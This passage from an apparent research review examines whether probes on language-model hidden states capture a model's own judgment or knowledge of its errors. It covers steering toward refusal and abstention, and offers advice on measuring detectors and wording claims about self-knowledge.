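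| OLMo-3-7B | films | math | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The judgment direction carries over between subjects, unlike the correctness direction. Length and the probability of the answer don't explain this difference. When Lu removed the linear effect of these two factors from the scores, the judgment direction still had the higher AUROC in all eight tests, by 0.180 to 0.751.

The pattern also held on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, where Lu inserted each option's letter as the model's answer. The judgment direction led in 15 of 16 tests after Lu removed the effects of length and of the option's probability, and the count stayed the same when Lu also controlled for the answer letter. When Lu replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the judgment direction led in all 16 tests, although four of the margins could not be distinguished from zero.

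This is good evidence that a probe trained on correctness can end up reading something close to the model's own verdict. But the low correctness scores don't show that the hidden states lack further information about correctness. Suppose the correctness and endorsement directions overlap, so that along the correctness direction, being right raises an answer's score by 1 and being endorsed raises it by 2. An endorsed wrong answer then scores 2 and a rejected right answer scores 1, so the wrong answer ranks higher even though correctness raises the score. A logistic regression trained on such conflicts might find weights that cancel the effect of endorsement. Lu tested only differences of averages and acknowledges that other predictors could do better.

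In the conflicting cases, by definition, the model misjudged its own answer, so a probe that simply copied the model's judgment would score 0 on them. On all the answers that Lu kept, that probe would have an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.75, calculated from the published counts. The probes can therefore still be useful. They may even detect a kind of self-assessment, though Lu notes that the model's judgments could rest on familiarity, on how fluent an answer sounds, or on a general habit of endorsing or rejecting answers. Llama, for example, rejected two thirds of its own right answers about films. Lu didn't test whether another model could predict these judgments, so the results don't show that the signal is private to the model.

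### Presence and use

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) describe a model that failed to report information its hidden states contained. They showed the model nine sentences, altered its hidden states for one of them and asked which one had changed. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a probe identified the sentence with 98.3% accuracy, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. Even before training, when the weights were random, a probe reached 37.2%.

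By the end of training, the model could answer the question 89.6% of the time, but this fell to 37.7% when the alteration came a few layers later. A model's failure to report something in one setup therefore doesn't prove that it is unable to report it.

Kazei tested more directly whether the model uses such a signal, by steering Qwen3-1.7B on ConfabQA. Kazei took the direction of a probe that separates upcoming refusals from wrong answers and added it to the hidden state only at the last token of the prompt. When the added vector was nearly as large as the hidden state, 97% of 30 formerly wrong answers began with a typical refusal opening, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". But only 30% ended up as refusals. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer.

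Pushing away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers and left 93 to 100% of correct answers intact. Stronger pushes toward refusal left only 53 to 57% intact. Kazei then forced the model to begin with the refusal phrase, without changing its hidden states, and again about a third of the responses became refusals. The direction therefore seems to control the model's opening words rather than its access to the fact.

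The model uses this direction, but that doesn't show that the direction is a sign of self-knowledge. All 147 of Qwen's refusals on ConfabQA were to questions about events after its training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. The model may be refusing because of the date, which is visible in the text of the question.

Kazei also pushed along the direction of the correctness probe and found no comparable effect. The few answers that changed did so about equally in both directions. This is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal, because a push can't supply a missing fact. A better test would measure whether the push makes the model hedge or abstain.

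Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma abstained by steering it along a direction they derived for confidence. They defined confidence as the probability of the model's best answer minus the probability of the option to abstain, so the direction may encode an inclination to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. Steering toward low confidence also made Gemma abstain more without making it much better at choosing which questions to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% under the strongest steering toward low confidence, compared with 53.7% under the opposite steering.

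Their results for GPT-4o avoid this problem because they measured its confidence before offering it the option to abstain. That confidence predicted which questions it later declined, and its effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty or any feature of its text. This suggests that GPT-4o uses its confidence when deciding whether to abstain, though it seems to use it poorly. It declined 56.6% of the questions, but accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.90, so under the normal model used earlier, declining the same number of questions, starting with the least confident, would have raised accuracy to roughly 94%.

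The same team makes a stronger claim in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026). Hidden states just after the answer predicted whether a model would detect its own error, even after accounting for its stated confidence. They also predicted which errors it could correct, which none of the behavioral signals did. The team calls this a second-order signal because it can disagree with the model's answer. Singh and colleagues' condition is stricter, since an estimate of the question's difficulty could also disagree with the answer without representing anything about the model.

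### When a shortcut is good enough

Someone who wants fewer wrong answers may not care whether a probe reads the model's knowledge. On ConfabQA, Qwen3-1.7B attempted 637 of the 784 questions and got 235 right, or 37%. A detector that recognized only whether a fact is well known, and blocked answers about all other facts, would show users 143 answers, of which 89, or 62%, would be right. It would block 348 wrong answers and 146 right ones. Using it would be worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 42% as much harm as a right answer does good.

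The detector would not block the other 54 wrong answers, which are all to questions that look easy. They would make up 38% of the answers users see and may be the errors users are least likely to check. If users began to ask only about well-known facts, the detector would never block anything, even though its AUROC on the original questions would not change.

For such a detector, the error rate among the answers it lets through is therefore more informative than its overall AUROC. Teams should measure this rate on recent questions from their own users, and again whenever the mix of questions changes. They should also compare the probe with a text-only baseline, which may be sufficient and doesn't need access to the model. Where confident errors could do serious harm, they will need to check the answer itself, for example with a search or a second model.

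### Wording the claim

Researchers can describe most results accurately without saying that a model "knows" anything. The examples below assume a probe on Llama, tested on held-out questions.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The probe beats chance. | "The probe predicts which TriviaQA questions Llama answers correctly." |
| It improves on text and popularity baselines. | "Llama's hidden states help predict its errors beyond the baselines we tried." |
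| It ranks right answers above wrong ones to the same question, and does so better than a reader of the text. | "The states contain information about whether a particular answer is right that our text reader missed." |
| It adds to external probes when the other model's result is held fixed. | "The states contain information about Llama's errors that we could not recover from Gemma or Qwen." |
| It follows Llama's judgment when that conflicts with correctness. | "The probe mainly predicts whether Llama would endorse its answer." |
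| Steering along the probe's weights changes how often Llama abstains, and random directions don't. | "This direction can affect Llama's decision to answer." |

We could claim that Llama has privileged information about its errors and uses it to decide whether to answer only if the evidence about external probes and the steering result both held for the same signal. Under a modest definition of self-knowledge, that might justify saying that Llama sometimes knows when it is likely to be wrong. Under Singh and colleagues' definition, we would also need evidence that Llama represents the signal as a fact about itself.
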